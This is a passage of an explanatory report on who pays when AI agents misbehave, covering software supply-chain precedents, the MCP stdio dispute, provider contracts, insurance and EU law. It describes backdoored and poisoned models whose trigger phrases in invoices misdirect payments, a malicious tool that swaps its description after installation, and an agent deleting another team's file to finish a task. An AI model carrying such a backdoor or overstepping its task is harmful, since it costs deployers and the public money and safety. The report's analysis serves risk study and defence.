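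The differences never changed the task's final result in this experiment, but it is not known how much they would matter if a real model chose the actions. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids the need for an exact match by rerunning a suspected step many times and measuring how the range of outcomes shifts. Its author has tested the method only on artificial cases with a known cause.

The wholesaler would probably have to work this way if its agent used a hosted model, since exact replay may be impossible when the provider controls the computers and the randomness. It could run the invoice a few hundred times with the phrase in the footer and a few hundred times without. A clear difference in the results would show that the phrase matters. To learn whether the phrase acts through the weights or through memory, it would repeat the comparison with an empty memory. These tests require access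 to the same version of the model. If that version were no longer available, whoever bears the burden of proof in court would be at a disadvantage.

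## How did software and cloud computing assign the same kind of risk?

Companies depended on computers and code that other people controlled long before they had AI agents. A business that rents computers from Amazon can't inspect the building that houses them, and a programmer who adds a free package to a product seldom reads all of it. Cloud providers responded by setting a fixed division of work between themselves and their customers. Software makers had no such division and instead developed tools for tracing components and reporting faults in them, often after something had gone badly wrong.

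### A line that auditors can check

The *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, divides security between AWS and its customers. AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, hardware, network and the software that lets many customers share one machine. Customers handle security "in" the cloud, which covers what they put there and how they configure it. A customer who rents a virtual machine must update the operating system and configure the firewall. One who only stores files leaves the operating system to AWS but still decides who may open the files.

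Cloud customers can check their own settings, while an auditor checks the provider's controls. According to AWS's *SOC* page, Ernst & Young examines AWS's controls against published accounting standards. Security reports come out twice a year, each covering 12 months. Customers can read the full reports under a confidentiality agreement, and a summary is public.

The line was useful in 2019, when an intruder took data on 106 million people from the American bank Capital One. The intruder reportedly got in through a firewall that the bank had misconfigured, as the security company Alert Logic recounts. Amazon stated that AWS "was not compromised in any way and functioned as designed". Capital One expected to spend $100–150 million on notifying the victims and monitoring their credit. Later that year, AWS introduced a safer version of the service that the intruder had exploited to obtain credentials,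 even though the old version had worked as designed.

Cloud providers, customers and regulators also needed years to agree on how to divide responsibility, according to PointGuard AI's *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire*, even though Microsoft's version had only 28 areas of control, six of them shared. PointGuard, which sells AI security software, cites one attempt at an AI equivalent with nearly 100 areas, 30 of them shared.

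CoSAI borrowed cloud computing's division of responsibility for its AI framework, but a model is harder to separate from what runs on it. AWS's hardware does much the same thing whatever its customers store there, while an agent's behaviour depends on both the model's weights and the deployer's text. An accounting firm could usefully audit how a provider vets its training data, but it couldn't certify what the model will do, because nobody has agreed on the criteria.

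### An update, a hidden component and a volunteer

The American company SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. In 2020, hackers believed to work for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in Orion's updates. FireEye, the security company that uncovered the campaign, found the backdoor in a component that carried SolarWinds' digital signature. SolarWinds' chief executive estimated that 18,000 customers may have downloaded the code, though far fewer suffered a break-in, according to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*. Those customers had followed the usual advice to install updates from a supplier they trust.

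In December 2021, security researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that records what a program is doing. Thousands of other software packages included Log4j. Many companies couldn't quickly find out where they had it, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB Review*, a summary of an American government inquiry. The board expected unpatched copies to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

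XZ Utils is a free compression tool found on most Linux systems. In 2022, people pressed its maintainer, Lasse Collin, for faster releases and a new maintainer, and he reminded them that it was "an unpaid hobby project". Those people were probably fake identities, according to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). A helpful contributor using the name Jia Tan gained Collin's trust over two years, became a maintainer, and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that could give an attacker control of some Linux machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it before it reached most servers. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* notes that Freund, like Collin, was an unpaid volunteer.

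### Lists, signatures and build records

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. A company that had one for each product could have searched them for Log4j instead of asking every supplier. But none of the nearly 80 organisations that the Cyber Safety Review Board consulted had used these lists to find Log4j, as FedScoop reported, and some had no lists at all.

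The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. An AI bill of materials for Composer 2 could have listed Kimi K2.5 on launch day. If someone later found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, Cursor's customers would know to ask about it.

They still wouldn't have known whether they had the backdoor. A program that includes a faulty version of Log4j contains the faulty code, and an engineer can check whether the program ever runs it. Composer 2 contains Kimi K2.5's weights as altered by further training. In the experiments on retraining, attacks still succeeded between 7 and 100 per cent of the time afterwards. A bill of materials also wouldn't reveal poisoned data, since it might name a collection of web pages but wouldn't identify 250 bad documents among them.

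To digitally sign a model file, the publisher runs it through a hash function, which produces a short number that changes if anyone alters even one weight. The publisher then signs that number with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file is the one the publisher signed. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models this way.

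Signing the weights would stop an intruder at a host or download site from swapping them unnoticed. But a signature doesn't reveal a fault introduced before signing, as SolarWinds' customers learned, and it covers only the exact file that was signed. After Anysphere's first round of training, a signature from Moonshot would no longer have matched the weights, so Anysphere would have had to sign the new ones itself, including any fault Moonshot had left in the base model.

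A build process turns the source code that programmers write into the file that users install. Build provenance is a record of how that file was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades this evidence by level. Level 1 requires a record of the build. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign the record, and Level 3 requires that service to be hardened against tampering during the build.

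The XZ Utils package that Jia Tan released contained a malicious script that was missing from the public source code. A trustworthy build record, or an independent rebuild, could have exposed the difference. The rest of the backdoor was in the public source, hidden in test files. The project had noted years earlier that people had made many of its test files by hand, so "there is no better 'source code' than the files themselves". Reviewers couldn't read these files, so they had little reason to look at them closely.

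A model's weights are a far larger file of that kind. A provider could record the training code, the fingerprints of the datasets and the machines it used, but hardly anyone could check the record by repeating the training. A large run costs too much, and its calculations are split across thousands of chips, so small differences in the order of addition usually produce different weights. Even a perfect record would list a poisoned web page as a legitimate input.

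Model signing and AI bills of materials are therefore available in 2026 but do little against latent misbehaviour. Evidence for agent defences in general is also thin. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and found 660 links between a particular safeguard and a particular attack. Researchers had directly assessed the safeguard against that attack in only 278 of them, or 42 per cent. This figure covers all kinds of safeguard together, including signing and provenance checks.

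### Giving a flaw a number

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. With XZ Utils this took about a day. On 28 March 2024, Freund reported the flaw to the Linux distributor Debian and a private mailing list for distributors. Red Hat, another distributor, gave it the number CVE-2024-3094 in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and Debian went back to an older version. Freund told the public the next day, and everyone could then use the number to search for the flaw and know they meant the same one.

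The number is useful because somebody can state which versions have the flaw. Suppose the wholesaler proves that a phrase in an invoice makes its agent pay the wrong account in 2 per cent of attempts. There is no agreed way to number such a behaviour. Another company's fine-tuned copy of the model might make the same mistake in 70 per cent of attempts or never, and that copy might behave differently in another harness.

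A model is also harder to repair than conventional software, where a patch can change a few lines and leave the rest alone. Retraining the model may change how the agent handles every other invoice, so the wholesaler would have to repeat its trials.

Providers of hosted models can withdraw a faulty version from all their customers at once, which the maintainers of Log4j could not do. But nobody can recall downloaded weights or the models that other companies have built from them.

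Someone who finds a flaw also needs someone willing to accept the report. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a security company that had reported flaws in several AI tools complains that vendors almost always replied that the flaw wasn't their problem. By its account, the vendors took responsibility for the model, which deployers can't inspect, but treated prompt injection, among other things, as out of scope. The article names no vendors, so outsiders can't check whether the complaint is fair.

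### The Cyber Resilience Act

Disclosure used to be mostly voluntary (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes it a legal duty for manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include most software and hardware that connects to another device or a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027 (McCann FitzGerald, *Cyber Resilience Act*).

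A manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

A manufacturer must report a flaw in a third-party component, whether bought or downloaded, if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's product, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen. The component's maker may also have to report the flaw if that maker has put an affected product on the market, as Sorena's *Reporting obligations* explains. The duty starts when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that a customer's complaint can start the clock, and that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

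From December 2027, manufacturers must also exercise due diligence when they build in third-party components, including open-source ones. They must draw up a bill of materials covering at least the top-level components, and tell a component's maker or maintainer about any vulnerability they find in it. Manufacturers that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

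Suppose the wholesaler's software firm sells its payment agent as a program in the EU. From December 2027, it would have to examine the components it uses and would bear a cost if it didn't, so it would pass two of the three tests of ownership. But the Act wouldn't give it the training data or a reliable scanner. Due diligence presumably means the checks a careful firm could carry out, and a firm could do them all and still miss a backdoor.

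The Act's requirements for the company that trained the model are less clear. The Act defines software as computer code, which describes the payment agent better than a file containing only weights. It also largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so a provider of free weights may have no duty to report.

The reporting rules cover accidental misbehaviour poorly. The Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. A triggered backdoor would probably qualify once someone had traced the payment to it. When an agent deletes another team's file to finish its task, no attacker is involved, so the manufacturer would have to report the deletion only if it amounted to a severe security incident.

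Many of the companies concerned may not know about the Act. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 66 per cent of software producers were unfamiliar with it, a higher share than the year before. The reports the Act requires go to the authorities, while contracts and liability law determine whether the wholesaler gets its €40,000 back.

### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

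The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In its stdio mode, the agent's software starts a tool as a program on the same machine, using a command from its settings. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that several products let outsiders supply or change that command. The software ran whatever command it was given, and OX ran its own commands on six live services.

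OX first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, the report-writing agent in Cai, Kim and Liu's example. It traced the cause to Anthropic's code, through an adapter made by LangChain, which supplies software for building agents. Both companies replied that this was expected behaviour, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*. Anthropic wrote, "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability", because the user has to approve the change to the settings file. This answer is reasonable for a programming tool that asks its user first, but not for a web page where the attacker is the user, as in some of OX's other cases.

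Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio, but maintained that developers were responsible for securing their own code. The Model Context Protocol project's policy is similar. It states that a malicious tool can run any code as soon as someone starts it, and that stdio "is not a sandbox". Anyone who wants to restrict such a tool has to isolate it.

Others outside Anthropic defended this position. *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026) lists six other kinds of settings file that have for years been able to run commands when a programmer opens a project. On this view, a product that lets strangers choose which program to run has a fault of its own.

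OX objected that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover and fix the same danger. It wanted Anthropic to restrict the permitted commands in the official code libraries. OX said this would protect every product built on them at once, but each product would still have to adopt the new version, which can happen slowly, as Log4j showed. OX also found a way around a list of permitted commands in a product called Upsonic. Still, when so many developers make the same mistake, a safer default is probably worth having even if incomplete. AWS apparently reached a similar conclusion after the Capital One breach.

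The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls the protocol's security "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees", without explicitly taking either side. It also describes a demonstration in which a malicious tool showed a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to a hostile one after its second use. Much like SolarWinds' customers, the user had approved something that later changed.

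It was unclear even whom to ask for a fix. OX addressed its demands to Anthropic, but Anthropic had already donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. Both sides could read the code and agreed on what it did, but they disagreed about whether it was a flaw, and so about who had to act.

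The CVE numbers went to the products built on the protocol. OX listed ten CVEs and marked three as patched. It advised companies running a product without a fix to keep users' input away from it or switch it off.

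## What do contracts and insurance leave the deployer to bear?

When a customer loses money, the contract may determine who pays before anyone agrees whether the model was at fault. Most deployers accept their provider's standard terms, often with a click. Large buyers can negotiate, but the supplier often still starts from an ordinary software contract and adds a few clauses about agents, according to *Spotlight on agentic AI liability*, an article by the London law firm Bristows.

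### What three providers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern business use of its API. They took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, an entry in a database that tracks such documents. OpenAI has a Services Agreement for the same kind of customer, and a new version replaced the May 2025 text on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026). It has the same exclusion of indirect losses and, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, the same cap on liability. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular products. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5 under a lightly modified MIT licence, a short and very common open-source licence.

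An indemnity, in the table below, is a promise to pay if an outsider brings a claim against the other party.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Moonshot AI (Kimi K2.5 weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Services Agreement of May 2025, replaced on 1 January 2026; Service terms of 13 November 2026 | 17 June 2025 | January 2026 |
| Warranty | The service will match its documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" | None for the service or its outputs; "as is" | None; "as is" |
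| Limit on liability | The customer's payments over 12 months; no indirect losses; the limits lapse for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | The customer's fees over 12 months; no indirect losses | No liability at all |
| Indemnity from the provider | Claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property | The same | None |
| Indemnity from the customer | Claims related to the customer's own applications or content, or to use that breaks the agreement | Claims related to the customer's inputs, or to forbidden uses | None |
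| Notice of model changes | An email if an update materially reduces functionality | No clause | No clause, but a downloaded file doesn't change |
| Retirement of old versions | No clause | No clause | The customer can keep its copy |
| Logs | No right to see the provider's; customer content deleted within 30 days of the contract's end, with exceptions | No right to see the provider's; a separate data agreement governs retention | Whoever runs the model keeps its own |

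OpenAI's notice clause requires it to email customers only when an update reduces functionality. A customer who receives this email has five business days to decide whether to leave. But an update could improve a model's ordinary work and also give it a new hidden tendency, and OpenAI would not have to notify customers.

OpenAI's deletion clause could make it harder for a deployer to investigate an incident. If the deployer cancels its contract afterwards, OpenAI must delete the prompts and outputs within 30 days, unless the law requires OpenAI to keep them or the deployer has agreed otherwise in writing. To replay a failure, a deployer needs both the logs and the version of the system that was running at the time. Bristows' *Contracting for agentic AI and AI procurement* advises customers to settle in the contract what the supplier logs, in how much detail, and whether the customer can get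 the logs in a usable format. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys suggests that customers also consider requiring the supplier to keep earlier versions of the system, and warns that suppliers will try to pass on the cost.

On this one point the open-weight licence is the best of the three, since nobody can retire a file that the customer already has.

### A loss of $2 million

Suppose a bookkeeping firm pays its clients' bills with an agent that it built on a hosted model. It has paid the model's provider $60,000 over the past 12 months. An invoice with a trigger in it makes the agent send $2 million of one client's money to a stranger, and the money is gone. The firm accepts that it owes the client the full amount. Suppose also, generously, that the firm can prove that the fault lay in the model's weights. Its claim against the provider would then go roughly like this:

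1. The firm looks first at the indemnity, because that is the one promise without a cap. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's helps, since a misdirected payment has nothing to do with intellectual property.

2. It then needs a broken promise. OpenAI promised that the service would match its documentation, so the firm has to find a statement there that the model failed to live up to. Anthropic made no promise about what its model would do. The firm could accuse Anthropic of negligence instead, but the limits in Anthropic's terms apply to negligence too.

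3. The parties argue about what kind of loss this is. The firm calls the $2 million a direct loss, and the provider calls it an indirect one. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing from a large London law firm, warns that many of the losses a defective agent is likely to cause typically count as indirect. If the provider wins this argument, the firm probably recovers nothing.

4. If the firm wins, it meets the cap. For a loss D and fees F over 12 months, it can recover at most the smaller of D and F, which is $60,000, or 3 per cent. It bears the other $1.94 million.

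5. The firm can try to break the cap. OpenAI's does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but the evidence for either would be in OpenAI's own training records. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, though their limits apply only as far as the law permits.

Under OpenAI's agreement, if an intruder planted the backdoor because OpenAI had breached its promised security measures, the firm could claim indirect losses as well as direct ones, but the 12-month cap on the total would still apply.

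If the firm had downloaded Kimi K2.5 and run it on its own machines, the licence would leave it nothing to claim from Moonshot. If it had bought a finished agent from a software company that used those weights, it could claim against the software company, up to whatever cap that contract set. The software company would then be the one with nothing to claim from Moonshot. (Moonshot did add one condition to the MIT licence: the largest commercial products must display the name Kimi K2.5. It protects Moonshot's credit for the model and has no bearing on who pays for a fault.)

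The client never agreed to the cap, so it might sue the provider directly, which could leave the bookkeeping firm worse off. Under OpenAI's May 2025 text, the customer indemnifies OpenAI against outside claims related to the customer's applications, and the cap does not apply to indemnities. Taken literally, this would require the firm to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, even though the fault was in OpenAI's model. Anthropic's indemnity covers claims related to the customer's inputs, which include an invoice containing a trigger. But a customer of Anthropic has a better defence, because the indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's breach of contract or violation of law.

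Both providers send disputes with customers to arbitration, and Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action. If the same fault struck 100 bookkeeping firms, each would have to prove it separately to recover at most $60,000. Few would find that worth the cost of hiring experts. Arbitration is also usually private, so a firm that won might not be able to warn the other 99.

### The supplier, the customer and the bank

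Clifford Chance sees a contradiction in many technology contracts. The supplier controls "to a large degree" whether an agent stays within the permissions the customer has set, yet the customer bears the compliance consequences if the agent breaks the law. A customer that configured the agent correctly may still bear the whole loss. It may also have to explain the agent's behaviour to a regulator without a contractual right to the logs or the supplier's help.

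This is accurate for a company that rents a complete agent from the firm that trained the model. It fits the rest of the chain less well, because the supplier who signs the contract may be an integrator with little more control over a backdoor than its customer has. Negotiating a higher liability cap with an integrator gives the customer a better chance of being paid, if the integrator can afford it, but may make no difference to the party that could have searched the training data.

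Clifford Chance expects suppliers to offer better commitments as agents spread, just as suppliers did when companies began renting software over the internet. Until then, it recommends that deployers work out the worst case for each task and keep high-stakes decisions away from the agent where the contract gives little protection.

Banks have begun to include AI agents in their terms. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website make anyone who uses an AI agent responsible for errors that result when the agent misinterprets instructions, "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". This fairly describes what a backdoored agent does. The agent must also identify itself as one, and the bank may block it at any time. The clause's effective date is unclear from the page, whose footer still gives August 2016 as the last revision. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank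 of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) reported the clause in late November as part of tighter rules on outside access to accounts.

Wells Fargo introduced similar terms on 24 November, making customers responsible for what their agents do in their accounts, even when the agents make mistakes (Colliander, 2026, *Bankerna*). The same banks are building their own AI assistants. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that banks are leaving customers to bear the losses when their agents are hacked or make mistakes.

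The banks have a decent argument, since they did not choose the agent and can't see whether a trigger caused a payment order that arrives with the right credentials. But they can refuse the agent access. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors in October that unrestricted access by outside agents would expose clients and the bank to unacceptable risks (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*).

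Some customers are responsible for an agent's errors under both the agent provider's terms and their bank's. OpenAI sells personal agents called Dots that can make purchases, and its Service terms make the user responsible for what they do. If a Dot makes a wrong payment, OpenAI directs the user to raise the error promptly with the bank or payment provider. If that bank is JPMorgan, its terms also make the user responsible for agents' errors. Neither company has promised to pay, though the law may still give the user a claim, and JPMorgan's terms leave the bank's legal obligations to its clients in place.

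### Why providers cap their liability

A provider charges for the amount of text its model processes, so a request to draft a birthday poem may cost as much as one to approve a $2 million payment. The provider sees the text but usually doesn't know what is at stake, so it can't charge more for the riskier request.

Suppose a hypothetical provider has 10,000 customers that each pay $60,000 a year, or $600 million in all. If a fault costs 100 of them $2 million each, the losses come to $200 million. Without liability caps, the provider would owe a third of its annual revenue and have to raise prices for every customer, including those who only generate poems. If its liability to each customer is capped at a year's fees, it pays at most $6 million. Anthropic's terms call the limits "an essential basis of the bargain", and they are probably a good deal for a customer with a harmless use.

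This explains why a provider would refuse unlimited liability for everything its customers do. It explains less well why the refusal extends to the provider's own training data, because providers already accept uncapped liability for one risk from that data. Anthropic's intellectual property indemnity expressly includes the data it used to train the model. If a provider collects a web page that infringes a copyright and the owner sues a customer over it, the provider pays without a cap. But the customer bears any loss above 12 months' fees if the same page plants a backdoor.

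Both agreements keep the copyright promise narrow by excluding claims that arise from the customer's own data or from combining the model with other products. A provider could limit a promise about poisoned data in a similar way. That promise would be harder to keep, because the victim of a backdoor has to prove that one exists, while a copyright owner can point to the copied work. The size of the loss would also still depend on a use the provider can't see. A fixed ceiling of, say, ten times the annual fees would limit how much the provider could owe. For the bookkeeping firm, that would be $600,000, less than a third of its loss.

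### Insuring the rest

The firm's general liability policy probably won't pay the remaining $1.94 million, because such policies cover injury to people and damage to property, and this loss is purely financial. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, has also offered them optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. A professional liability policy, which covers mistakes in a firm's work for its clients, is more likely to pay. But in 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies of that kind, and a firm whose policy contains it would have no cover for the agent's payment. The law firm Clyde & Co (2026) describes insurance markets as hardening around AI, which generally means higher prices and stricter terms.

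Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for agents with audits. A policy that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed standard is useful if the model gets steadily worse, but it offers little protection against a backdoor. An agent that handles 20,000 invoices in a year and sends the payment for one of them to a thief is still right 99.995 per cent of the time, so the bookkeeping firm would need a policy that pays for a single wrong action.

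An insurer that sold such a policy would have difficulty holding enough in reserve if its customers all ran the same model. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $2 million. It expects to pay ten claims a year, or $20 million. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed $40 million in fewer than two years out of 1,000, so the insurer knows roughly how much to keep in reserve. Now suppose all the firms run the same model, and there is a 1 per cent chance a year that one fault causes every firm to lose $2 million. The expected loss is still $20 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $2 billion in the other, equal to 100 years of premiums at $20 million a year.

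Signing up more firms doesn't solve this. If σ² is the variance of one firm's loss, N the number of firms and ρ the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the average loss is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

If firms' losses are uncorrelated, pooling 1,000 firms reduces the variance of the average loss to a thousandth of σ², the variance of one firm's loss. If the correlation is only 0.1, the variance stays at about a tenth of σ², and pooling a million firms would hardly lower it further.

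Hurricanes also strike many customers at once, and insurers cover them by spreading their business over regions and buying insurance of their own. Insurers can use long records of hurricanes to set prices, but nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious backdoor in a released model, so the 1 per cent above is a guess. An insurer could try to spread its business over different models instead of regions, but it would have to know which model each customer depends on, and Cursor's customers couldn't have told it that on the day Composer 2 came out. Even models from different providers might fail together if the providers had collected the same poisoned web pages.

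## Who is liable under European Union law?

A contract can divide a loss only between the companies that signed it, but legislatures can give rights to outsiders and impose duties that no contract mentions. European Union law does both, in separate statutes. The AI Act obliges companies to document, test or monitor their AI, and lets authorities fine those that don't. Those fines go to the public purse rather than to victims. The Product Liability Directive obliges certain companies to compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if the companies were careful, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model.

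### The AI Act's duties and their dates

EU lawmakers passed the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the text. The main effect for agents is a delay for "high-risk" systems. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) lists the new dates.

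| Party | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Technical documents for the authorities; information for companies that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | All of the above; evaluation and adversarial testing; reduction of systemic risks; reports of serious incidents; cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
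| Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, data governance, documentation, logging, design for human oversight, a conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Use according to the instructions, competent human oversight, monitoring, reports of serious incidents, logs kept for at least six months | The same two dates |

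A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it is used in one of eight sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring or border control. Paying invoices isn't one of these areas. The furniture wholesaler and its software firm therefore have very few duties under the Act for their payment agent, before or after 2027, and any real help from the Act has to come from the model provider's duties.

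The Act uses "general-purpose model" for what is usually called a foundation model. Its provider must give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The minimum list includes the architecture, the licence, and the type, origin and curation of the training data. This information could help an integrator choose between two base models, but it wouldn't expose a backdoor, and the list doesn't include a test for hidden triggers.

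Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights and architecture public don't have to prepare the documents for authorities or for integrators, unless the model carries systemic risk. Reading a model's weights doesn't explain the model in the way that reading source code roughly explains a program, though lawmakers presumably thought it would. An integrator that downloads the weights may therefore end up with less information than one that rents a model through an API.

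The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must test such models, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring them to look for latent misbehaviour. But a systemic risk has to threaten public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. A backdoor that could empty the accounts of thousands of firms would probably qualify, but one that could rob a single wholesaler wouldn't. The definition of a serious incident leaves a similar gap, because it covers only deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. A provider that learned of one misdirected payment would probably not have to report it.

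The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties of model providers since 2 August 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute said that the Commission sent out requests for information about three weeks later. Uuk cited a press report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the recipients. Model providers that fail to document or test can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that did both diligently and still missed a backdoor would owe no fine.

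### When an integrator becomes a provider

An integrator that retrains a model may take on the provider's duties itself. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that draw the line by computing power. The integrator becomes the provider of the modified model if

C_new > C_base / 3,

where C_new is the number of operations in its own training and C_base the number that went into the original. If the base model took 6 × 10^24 operations, the line is at 2 × 10^24. An integrator that doesn't know C_base uses a third of a fixed figure: 10^23 for an ordinary general-purpose model, and 10^25 for one with systemic risk. Anysphere's heavy retraining of Kimi K2.5 might have crossed the line. A firm that fine-tunes a large model on a few thousand old invoices won't come near it.

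Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how retraining affects a backdoor. Hu and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning can make a planted behaviour usable even if it hardly showed in the base model. An integrator's fine-tuning could presumably have this effect well below the threshold. Crossing the threshold would not help much with an inherited fault, because the preamble to the Act limits a fine-tuner's duties to its own modification. Anysphere would have to document the data it added, but any duty to document the data behind Kimi K2.5 would remain with Moonshot.

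Article 25, by contrast, concerns finished systems. A deployer, distributor or integrator can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its name on one, substantially modifying one, or putting an ordinary system to a high-risk use. Hiring is one of the eight high-risk areas. If the wholesaler also used its invoice-reading agent to sort job applications, then from December 2027 it would have all of a provider's duties, including risk management and data governance, for an agent built on a model it can't inspect.

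The software firm that originally supplied the agent would then have to cooperate and give the wholesaler information and reasonable technical access. But it escapes this duty if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a careful firm will say so in its terms. Article 25 also requires a high-risk provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. Makers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The provider of an open-source model is therefore formally required to make a written agreement with the wholesaler, but it is unclear how the wholesaler would get one from a company that publishes its model for anyone to download.

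### The Code of Practice and its risk owners

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of commitments that model providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its rules on risk ownership address only part of the problem. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret those rules, explains that Commitment 8 covers "who at a provider" is responsible for managing systemic risk. A provider must assign responsibility for oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give the people who hold these four responsibilities enough staff, money, computing power and information. It must also promote a healthy risk culture.

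Risk ownership under the Code resembles two of the tests of ownership used here, since it gives someone a duty and the means to carry it out. But all four roles are inside one company. An executive at the provider may own the risk that a model helps with cyberattacks, and the Code will require the provider to fund that executive's work. This kind of ownership covers only systemic risk, and it doesn't settle whether Moonshot or Anysphere is responsible for a fault that passes from one to the other.

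### A person injured

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. It entitles people, but not companies, to compensation for certain kinds of damage from a defective product, without proving that anyone was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under the old law (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

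Suppose a software firm builds an agent on an open-weight model and sells it to households to control their heating, locks and garage doors. A phrase in a delivery message triggers a backdoor, and the agent closes the garage door on a resident, breaking her arm.

The agent is a product, because the directive covers software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The software firm is its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that only sold the agent under its own brand would be a manufacturer as well. The weights are probably a component, which can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible", so the resident can also claim against the model provider. Renting the model through an API would probably not change this, since a component can also be a digital service that the product needs to work. If the provider is outside the EU, its importer or its authorised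 representative in the EU is liable too. It is also unclear who counts as the importer when anyone can download the weights.

Neither company can escape liability by blaming whoever planted the backdoor. When a product is defective, a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security flaw. The model provider has a better argument if the agent's design was at fault, because a component maker isn't liable for a defect that comes from the design of the larger product. For instance, the software firm may have let the agent open and close doors in response to text from strangers without any check.

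#### Proving the defect

The resident must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The European Parliament and Council recognised that manufacturers know far more about a product than the people it injures, and softened the burden of proof in several ways:

- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes a defect.
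- The court also presumes a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use (the preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle) or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that damage.
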